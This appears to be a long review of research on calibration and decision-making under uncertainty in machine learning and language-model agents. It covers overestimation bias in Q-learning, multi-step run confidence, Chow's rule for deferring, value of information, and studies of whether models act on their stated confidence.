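Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found much larger false gains in a realistic simulation of programmes that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method fits a model of employment to past records, uses it to choose the cities, and then uses a model again to predict the result. In the simulation, this method produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching have reported gains of 22% to 75%.

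Accuracy and calibration on past records did not prevent this. Splitting the records in two, so that one model chooses the cities and another evaluates the choices, does not prevent it either, because the techniques that stop a model from overfitting can bias both models in the same direction. These errors may be small for the assignments in the records and much larger for those the new policy selects. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated the gains with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that chose the decisions.

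The simulation doesn't show that real matching programmes bring no benefit. The researchers behind one programme have since begun an evaluation that doesn't use a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the early results promising. Such an evaluation is simplest when past assignments were random. It uses only the people who were sent where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. If a trial had assigned drugs A and B by coin toss, about half of the patients would have received the drug that the agent prefers, and 50% of those patients would have recovered. With dozens of cities, few refugees will have gone where the new policy would have sent them, so the estimate becomes noisy.

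### The same bias in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by reinforcement often has to estimate values it has not yet observed. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After taking the action, it receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and moves its estimate towards

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is the highest estimated value among the next actions, used without any correction for error. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) gives the example of a state in which every action has a true value of zero. Some of the estimates are above zero and some are below, so their maximum is positive.

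If ten actions all have a true value of zero and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. This excess carries over into the estimate for the previous state, then into the one before that, and new errors add to it at every step. If errors of this size were independent in every state and γ were 0.9, the bias b would settle at 13.9, the solution of b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54), even though every true value is zero. Real errors are less regular, but they spread in the same direction. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) points out that overestimates spread more easily than underestimates because the agent selects the actions it has overestimated.

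Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates based on different experience. One selects the next action and the other supplies its value:

r + γ · Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′))

Argmax means the action with the highest estimate. If an action looks best in Q₁ because a chance error raised its estimate, there is no reason to expect the same error in Q₂. In the example with ten plans, an independent second estimate of the winning plan would average 1.09, its true value.

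However, Q-learning needs the value of the best action, which averages 1.54 in that example. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) explains why double Q-learning tends to underestimate this value slightly. The second estimate on average equals the true value of whichever action the first one selected, and no action is worth more than the best one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) applied the method to neural networks by training two value functions, each using the other's estimates. Across 57 Atari games, this overestimated less and scored better than Double DQN, an earlier method that trains only one value function.

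*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes a method that lets the developer adjust the bias in an agent's value estimates. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and chooses the action whose lowest estimate is highest. With one estimate per action, this is ordinary Q-learning. Adding more estimates lowers the values, eventually below the true ones.

Overestimation is more dangerous when an agent learns only from fixed records. An agent that can act will eventually try an overrated action, receive a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. An agent that learns from hospital records never gets this correction, and its largest errors are likely to concern treatments that few patients received. A common response is deliberate pessimism. Lin and colleagues give one form of it, which replaces an estimated reward μ with

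μ − β · σ

where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose the records suggest that 60% of patients recover with a common drug, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and 70% with a rare one, with an uncertainty of 15. If β is 1, the agent compares 58% with 55% and chooses the common drug.

Pessimism does not require a prior, but someone has to choose β, and σ has to be large wherever the estimate is poor. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistake would give a small σ for a poor estimate. The adjusted values are also too low by design. The hospital in this example should still expect 60% of its patients to recover, so a pessimistic agent needs separate, calibrated estimates to report what it will achieve. The agent may also never learn that the rare drug is better.

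### Why step probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Even an agent that assigns the right probability to each step may not know how likely the whole run is to succeed. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent always gives 50%, so it is calibrated on both. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%.

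If one coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in both cases.

The difference is the correlation ρ between the two results, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. For steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

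P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the product p₁p₂ is 0.25 and the last term is 0.25 times ρ, so the formula gives 50% when ρ is 1 and 0% when ρ is −1. For two steps at 90% each with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 83.7%, compared with 81% for the product alone.

In longer runs, the exact rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, each being the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Lin and colleagues derive how far this differs from the step's overall success rate p:

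difference = ρ · √(p(1 − p)) · √((1 − R) / R)

Here R is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ is now the correlation between that event and the success of this step. The same correlation makes a larger difference when R is smaller. For a step with a 90% success rate and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 1 percentage point when R is 90% and 6 points when R is 20%.

Overconfidence in individual steps can explain why an agent that multiplies its confidences gets a number that is too high. Positive correlation between steps cannot explain this, because it makes the product too low. If an agent gives 99% for each of 50 steps and the true conditional probability is 98%, it will expect to succeed in 61% of runs but succeed in only 36%. Lin and colleagues found that errors compounded this way in chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single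 answers, and multiplying the confidences raised it to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were correlated, overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the gap, and dependence had an effect about a tenth as large.

These results also depend on what counts as a successful step. The coin example judges each step by its own goal. Lin and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, in which a step succeeds only if the run can still succeed afterwards. In the case where the run never succeeds, the first step would then always count as a failure, so 50% would no longer be calibrated for it. They conclude that this definition removes the problem, but it does not help in the other case, where one toss decides both steps. Each step still succeeds half the time, so the product is still 25%, although the run succeeds 50% of the time. The product is right only if the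 agent raises its confidence in the second step to 100% after the first one succeeds. The stricter definition is also hard to use, because finding out whether a run can still succeed is the original problem.

Many agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong blood test, notices, and orders the right one, the run may still succeed even though a step failed. A formula that requires every step to succeed does not describe such a run.

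Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a task. They repeated each task several times to avoid mistaking differences in task difficulty for dependence between steps. When they counted a step as successful unless it moved the agent further from the goal, the correlation between steps for the model Qwen3.5-9B was only 0.035. When they required the step to make progress, it was 0.395. Even under the lenient definition, the effect of the dependence accumulated over many steps. Multiplying the step success rates predicted that 49% of runs would have no failed step among the first 20, but 62% had none.

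### Stated confidence over a whole run

Step probabilities aren't enough to determine how likely a run is to succeed, so researchers also ask agents for that estimate directly. Lin and colleagues call such an estimate calibrated if it matches the success rate at every step separately. For example, among runs that have reached step 10 with an estimate of 60%, 60% should eventually succeed, and the same must hold at step 20.

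Their metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is easier to satisfy. It pairs the estimate at each step with the run's final result, bins all the pairs together and computes the ordinary ECE, so errors at different steps can cancel. If runs with an estimate of 60% succeed 75% of the time at step 1 and 45% of the time at step 5, and both groups are the same size, the metric records no error. The researchers therefore also report the signed gap, which is the average estimate minus the success rate, for each part of the run.

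Of the four models tested, two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question, and two carried out tasks in ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
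| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates. Two were underconfident at the start, which the pooled error does not show. Recalibration can hide the problem further. A single isotonic correction reduced the TC-ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

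Part of the reason is that successful runs tend to end early. For Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest kind of household task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run still going at step 45 will therefore probably fail, but the stated probabilities of success did not fall enough to reflect this.

Lin and colleagues fitted a very simple baseline that can use the same fact, a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. In ALFWorld it beat stated confidence on calibration, Brier score and AUROC for both models. Its AUROC was 0.755 on Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 on Llama's, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.293 is below 0.5, which means that it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

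The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which learned from labelled runs. But using labelled runs to recalibrate Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence raised its AUROC only to 0.549. For Llama, recalibration replaced the estimates with roughly the average success rate, which brought the TC-ECE almost to zero but left the estimates unable to separate successful runs from failed ones.

On HotpotQA, where most runs had about three steps, the step number contained little information. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the baseline did, but was much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were too uncertain to show which was better. A developer therefore has to test stated confidence on the agent's own task and can use the step number, which is easy to compute, as the baseline it should beat.

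Well-calibrated confidence in single actions would not substitute for well-calibrated confidence in the whole run. In ALFWorld, both models' confidence in their actions was too low on average at each of the 50 steps, while their confidence in the whole run was too high near the end. Adjusting one based on the error in the other would make it worse.

The ALFWorld runs also show how early an agent would need a warning. Among runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both models were about 85% confident in their action at that step. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error.

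These long runs used small models in one simulated environment. The only leading commercial model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did only the short task, so the size of these errors in the best current agents is unknown.

### Scoring the finished run

Another approach is to have a language model read the record of a finished run and estimate whether it succeeded. Asking for a single number works poorly, so King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, break the question up. The model splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims that must all be true. If the task was to fix a bug, the smaller claims might be that the bug is gone and that the change caused no new ones. The model then attaches evidence from the record to each claim and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. It gives each claim a probability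 in a separate call, and the final confidence is the product of these probabilities.

The method doesn't need labelled runs, repeated runs or access to token probabilities. King and colleagues tested it on runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks that need particular skills). Every method in the table used the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, to judge the runs. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

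| Method | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Share of ten true-or-false judgments | 0.24 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Token probability of the agent's last action | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

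The graphs had the lowest ECE on every benchmark and cost 4 to 7 cents per run, but they were not clearly better at telling successful runs from failed ones. A single stated probability had a higher AUROC on software tasks and on runs by Claude Code, a different agent system. On the Claude Code runs, the graphs reduced the ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.54.

The graphs' Brier scores were also close to those of a constant prediction. The graphs scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks, while always predicting each benchmark's average success rate (73%, 39% and 49%) would score 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graphs are therefore most useful where nobody knows the success rate, since anyone with enough labelled runs to estimate it could get most of the same performance by always predicting that rate.

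The product also treats the claims as independent, an assumption that fails in the coin example. This error may partly cancel another, because language models tend to be overconfident about each claim, while multiplication makes the total too low if the claims tend to be true together. Five claims at 90% each give a total of 59%. A comparison on separate development data fits this explanation. The ECE was 0.35 when the model built the graph but then gave one overall probability, and 0.10 when it scored the claims separately and multiplied the scores. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separate scoring and how much from multiplication. King and colleagues report that the method also kept its advantage after temperature scaling, so lower confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

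For a more direct test of whether decisions improved, King and colleagues calculated the average utility of accepting or rejecting each run, over a range of penalties for accepting a failure. Rejecting every run scores zero. On the office workflows, acting on a single stated probability scored −0.57, acting on the token probability scored 0.04, and acting on the graphs scored 0.08. Replacing overconfident estimates prevented large losses, but the graphs added little more.

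Lin and colleagues mention an alternative called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which fits a simple model to features of the whole run. It requires labelled runs. They did not test it, so it cannot be compared directly with the graphs or the step-number baseline. A confidence estimate for a finished run also comes too late to help the agent decide whether to stop or continue.

A developer could run an agent several times and submit the result with the highest confidence, but this brings back the optimiser's curse. Suppose two runs of the same task have the same forecasts as drugs A and B in the table. Each run's confidence is calibrated, but a developer who always submits the result with the higher confidence will expect 55% of submissions to succeed when only 50% will.

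## How agents weigh the cost of error against the cost of finding out more

An agent that doubts its answer can often decline to give it, ask an expert, run a test or look something up, but each of these has a cost. In the simplest case, the agent chooses once between answering and declining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs C, declining costs d and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C. Answering is cheaper than declining when this is less than d, which rearranges to

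p > 1 − d/C

Chow's rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of it in 1970. Under this rule, if sending an image to a doctor costs a tenth as much as a wrong label, a network should label an image only when it is more than 90% confident in the label.

When the two kinds of error have different losses, the system compares the loss from declining to decide with the expected loss of its better action. With the earlier losses of 9 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless treatment, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 9p and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, where p is now the risk of disease. If a referral has a loss of 0.3, it is the best option when both of these exceed 0.3, which happens for risks between 3.3% and 70%. A patient with a 5% risk should therefore see the doctor, even though the network is 95% confident that the patient is healthy. A referral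 with a loss above 0.9 is never worthwhile, because the better action's expected loss never exceeds 0.9.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers call this selective prediction and usually evaluate it with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, which is a different measure from the coverage of a prediction set. Risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, a developer sorts the cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, and computes the risk as the system answers more of them.

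Suppose a network has 400 images, in four groups of 100 with decreasing confidence.

| Coverage | Error rate in the group just added | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 75% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 40% | 17.5% |

Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the cases. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* plots its mirror image, accuracy against the share of cases the system declines, and reports the area under it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the area ranged from 0.04 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that knows more answers also gets a larger area, so the difference is not all due to better confidence.

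The curve does not show how many images to answer. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, Chow's rule answers only the two groups with error rates below 10%. The 10 mistakes and 200 referrals together cost as much as 30 errors. A hospital might instead answer as many images as it can while keeping the average error rate on them within 10%. It would then answer 300 images, and the 30 mistakes and 100 referrals would cost as much as 40 errors, the same as referring every image. The 300 images include a group with a 20% error rate, where an answer costs on average twice as much as a referral.

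### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that declining costs the same in every case, but the doctor who receives the image may also be wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point whoever gives it. If the doctor is right with probability a and asking costs c, the network should ask when

p < a − c

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to judge language models. If the network is 70% confident and the doctor would be right 95% of the time, asking is worthwhile when the penalty for asking is below 0.25. If the doctor would be right only 60% of the time, the network should decide the case itself, even when there is no penalty for asking.

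An agent that can pass only some cases to a human should choose those where the human would most improve the chance of a correct decision, which are not always the cases where the agent is least confident. For example, a network might have a 70% chance of being right about a blurred image and a doctor 72%, while for a clear image the chances are 80% and 98%. If the doctor has time for only one, it should be the clear image, because the gain is 18 percentage points instead of 2.

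*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes learning to defer, which trains a classifier together with a rejector that decides when to pass a case to an expert. The rejector has to learn where the expert does better than the classifier, so it needs past cases with both the expert's answers and the correct ones. It may also need retraining when a different expert takes over. The paper's own design for research agents is simpler. It sends a decision to a reviewer whenever confidence falls below a set threshold, regardless of how reliable the reviewer is.

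### A radiology test that penalises confident errors

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared the models with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

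The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The other models included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so 758 may no longer be the highest score a model can reach.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but not the highest score. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better by declining more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

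Model accuracy on radiology cases has risen quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the test in September 2025, when radiologists got 83% of cases right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainee radiologists.

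The scoring in the second version is mild for medicine, because a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one earns. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If lower confidence levels work the same way with fewer points at stake, the best strategy is to claim the highest confidence whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and decline otherwise. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the scoring would then give a model no reason to report 60% and 95% confidence differently. The models might rank differently with a target of 90%, which would suit a hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis nine times as bad as a right one is good.

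### The value of information

A system that declines leaves the decision to someone else. An agent can instead pay for information and then decide for itself. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting:

value = Σₒ p(o) · maxₐ U(a | o) − maxₐ U(a)

Here o is a possible result, p(o) is its probability, and U(a | o) is the expected utility of action a after that result. The last term is the expected utility of the best action without the information. The value of the information can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. The agent should gather the information when its value exceeds the utility lost by gathering it.

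Suppose a blood test gives the right result for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. Leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 9, and treating a healthy one has a loss of 1. Of 100 patients with a 15% risk of disease, 15 are ill and 85 are healthy. On average, the test misses 1.5 of the ill patients and gives a false alarm for 8.5 of the healthy ones. If the hospital treats only those who test positive, its average loss per patient is (1.5 × 9 + 8.5 × 1) / 100 = 0.22. Without the test, it would treat everyone and lose 0.85 per patient. The test is therefore worth 0.63 per patient.

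For patients with an 80% risk, the same test is worth nothing. A negative result would lower the risk to 31%, which is still above the treatment threshold of 10%, so the hospital would treat them either way. The test would still reduce the entropy of the diagnosis, so an agent that bought information to reduce its uncertainty would waste money on it.

### A search among three boxes

An agent can often gather information several times, and the value of one check depends on what the agent would do after it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett study this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) with a variant of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box, which ends the game, or first check whether a box contains the prize. Every check multiplies the final prize by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

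Suppose the chances for three boxes are 60%, 30% and 10%. Choosing the likeliest box at once has an expected value of 0.6. To find the value of checking it first, the agent works backwards from what happens if that box is empty. The chances for the other two boxes are then 75% and 25%. If γ is 0.8, choosing between them at once is worth 0.75. Another check would reveal for certain where the prize is, which is worth 0.8, so the agent should check again. The value of the first check is therefore

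0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736

This is more than 0.6, so the agent should check. If γ is 0.5, a second check is worth less than choosing at 75%. The first check is then worth 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the agent should guess without checking.

| Multiplier per check (γ) | Value of choosing now | Value of checking first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.736 | Check until the location is certain |
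| 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.630 | Check once, then choose |
| 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.585 | Choose now |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.450 | Choose now |

Ding and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to choose a box when its probability exceeds γ and to check otherwise. It fails when γ is 0.65, because the most likely box has a probability of only 60% and an agent using the shortcut would check, although choosing is worth more. The shortcut leaves out the possibility that the agent may still be unsure after finding the first box empty. Ding and colleagues prove the full calculation, which includes this possibility, and use it as their standard.

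### What a model does with the probabilities

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 100 three-box problems. They gave it γ every time but the probabilities in only half of the conditions, and ran it with and without written reasoning.

| Condition | Runs that matched the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
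| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.441 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model needed both. In one problem, the boxes' probabilities were 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. When given these probabilities, the model calculated an expected value of 0.192 for checking and 0.68 for choosing the most likely box, so it chose that box. Without them, it treated the boxes as equally likely and still concluded that it should guess at once, but it had no way to tell which box to pick. No agent could reliably find the best policy without the probabilities, so the 23% is not a fair measure of the model's reasoning. The 94% is more informative because it shows that even a small model can do this calculation when it has the probabilities.

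Real tasks rarely come with probabilities, so an agent has to estimate them. Ding and colleagues tested this on two more realistic tasks. The first used 1,000 factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after one search. A search multiplied the reward by a γ between 0.1 and 0.65, so searching was worthwhile when

γ × (chance of being right after searching) > chance of being right from memory

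The model's stated confidence in its memory was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.029, and the researchers put the corrected confidence in the prompt.

The second task was to answer a question about a data file whose format had three hidden features, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. The agent could test a feature or run code that assumed a format, and each action reduced the reward. File names gave hints about the format, and a small separate network turned these hints into probabilities. It predicted the features correctly 67% of the time, about as well as the hints allowed.

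| Task and method | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: never search | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Questions: always search | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Questions: model decides | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Questions: model decides, with probabilities | 51.2% | 0.293 |
| Files: model decides | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Files: model decides, with probabilities | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Files: reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 0.259 |
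| Files: reinforcement learning, with probabilities | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the agent to respond to costs. On every task, the trained agent tested at least one feature before running any code, whether a run of code cost half as much as a test or four times as much. It did this even though the training rewards took the costs into account and the training data contained the link between file names and formats. With the probabilities in its prompt, the agent ran code first more often when running code cost relatively little.

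However, the probabilities raised the average reward by only about 0.01 in each comparison. On the questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance. On the files, the gain after reinforcement learning was 0.022 when running code cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when the costs were equal. When running code cost two or four times as much as a test, the researchers could not detect a difference, probably because testing first is then close to the best policy.

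Given the same probabilities as the trained agent, a fixed routine that ran code first did about as well at every cost ratio except the highest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from good probabilities, and less from adapting to the cost ratio. When the researchers replaced the trained agent's probabilities with equal ones for every format, its average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. With confidently wrong probabilities, it fell to 0.203, below the reward of the agent that had none.

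These tasks are also short. An agent that takes 50 steps needs to know how likely the whole run is to succeed if it stops now and if it continues, but the trajectory calibration described in the previous section was often poor. Lin and colleagues add that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage, and not on a low chance of success alone. For example, asking an expert has no value if a run has a 20% chance of success and the expert could not raise it.

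### Costs that nobody states

In all of these experiments, the prompt stated the cost of every action, but users seldom do this. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program does not usually say what a failed fix would cost, or how much they would pay to avoid a ten-minute wait.

Whether an agent should buy more information can depend entirely on how much the user would lose from a wrong answer, which the agent may not know. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right, and a check costing 2 dollars would make it certain. If a wrong answer would cost the user 5 dollars, the expected loss without the check is 1.50 dollars, so the check is not worth buying. If it would cost the user 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is 300 dollars, so the check is worth buying. Both users may type the same request, and better calibration would not help the agent tell them apart.

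Developers often handle this trade-off by having an agent follow the same routine for every user. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and that the coding agent SWE-agent starts by reading the existing code. A fixed routine suits some users but wastes other users' time.

An agent could ask the user about the costs, but asking takes up the user's time, so the agent also has to weigh whether to ask. Asking is most useful when a check would be worthwhile under some plausible costs but not others. If a check would be worthwhile for every plausible user, the agent can check without asking. Language models would also need to notice that a cost is missing, which the small models in the first section usually failed to do.

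Training on many different costs helps, but not always when costs fall outside the training range. You et al. trained three small models to decide when to consult an expert, with waiting costs of up to 0.4 points. On new questions with costs in that range, regret fell by 59% to 87%. At costs of 0.4 to 0.7 points, regret fell for two models but rose for the third, SmolLM3-3B. Training also made all three models less consistent. They became more likely to make different choices when the expert's accuracy and fee changed but the expected score from asking stayed the same.

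### Errors that cannot be undone

An expected-utility calculation can treat permanent harm as a very large loss if the probability of harm is known. An agent that learns by trial has to estimate that probability by acting. To be 95% sure that an action causes harm less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 trials without any harm. If the true rate is 1%, 300 trials will cause three cases of harm on average. This may be acceptable for a program that recommends films, but not for one that chooses drug doses.

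Plaut and colleagues examine this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), defining a catastrophe as irreparable harm. They point out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most algorithms with theoretical guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is safe only if catastrophe is impossible.

In one model, an agent acts over many rounds, and its payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances rather than their sum, so even small risks matter over time. An agent that is 99.9% likely to be safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The agent can ask a mentor what to do in any round, but it should not ask too often.

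One proof shows that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the agent can apply what it learns from one situation to similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask about a shrinking share of rounds and still end up almost as safe as the mentor.

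The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it offers little protection if the mentor makes fatal mistakes. The agent also has to recognise when a situation differs from those it has asked about, and the earlier results on unfamiliar images show that networks are often confident in such situations. The mentor must also reply before the agent acts, since advice on whether to delete a database is useless after the deletion.

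### Whether models act on their confidence

All of these methods require a model to use its confidence when deciding whether to act, decline or ask. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models acted as if errors hardly mattered. It gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

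The researchers then used ordinary software to apply Chow's rule to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

The paper presents this as evidence that models fail to use what they know, but on this dataset their stated confidence was also far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. A model that acted perfectly on its own confidence would still have lost points. Even with the rule, every score stayed below zero, the score for declining every question.

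In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four language models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models' confidence predicted which questions they would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as the question's topic.

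To test whether confidence caused the choice to answer or abstain, the researchers changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activity between questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it did not. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. In a final experiment, they told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a stated threshold, and the models abstained in line with it.

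The two studies' results probably differ because of what they asked the models to do. Kumaran and colleagues either warned the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" or gave them the confidence threshold. Neither prompt required a model to work out from a penalty how confident it should be before answering. The models also differed. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of questions even after the warning, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

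To test how models choose between answering and asking an expert, You et al. gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and cost. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, which agrees with Kumaran et al. But how often they asked depended little on the expert. When asking was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the models' rates of asking changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points, while the best policy would have raised them by 42 to 72 points.

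The models also asked the expert for help when doing so could only lower their score. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model scored at most −0.5 if it asked and the expert was right, but zero if it gave a wrong answer itself. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. Misjudged confidence can't explain this, because answering scored higher whether or not the model was right. The researchers had switched off the models' written reasoning and had chosen models that asked for help sometimes but not always, so the exact rates may not apply more widely. In a broader test of 46 models, including some commercial ones, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at this penalty.

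The difficulty seems to be in turning accuracy and cost into a comparison. In separate tests with only numbers, the seven models almost always identified the larger of two numbers. They chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time when given accuracies and costs, but 83% to nearly 100% of the time when given the two expected scores. However, in one set of tests, adding the expected scores to real questions lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points.

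Doing the comparison in separate software avoids that side effect. You et al. had eight models answer 2,000 trivia questions, with the larger model Qwen3-32B as the expert. They then kept all the answers fixed and used a simple rule to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its confidence on each question, so the gain came from comparing expected scores correctly, not from knowing which questions were hard.
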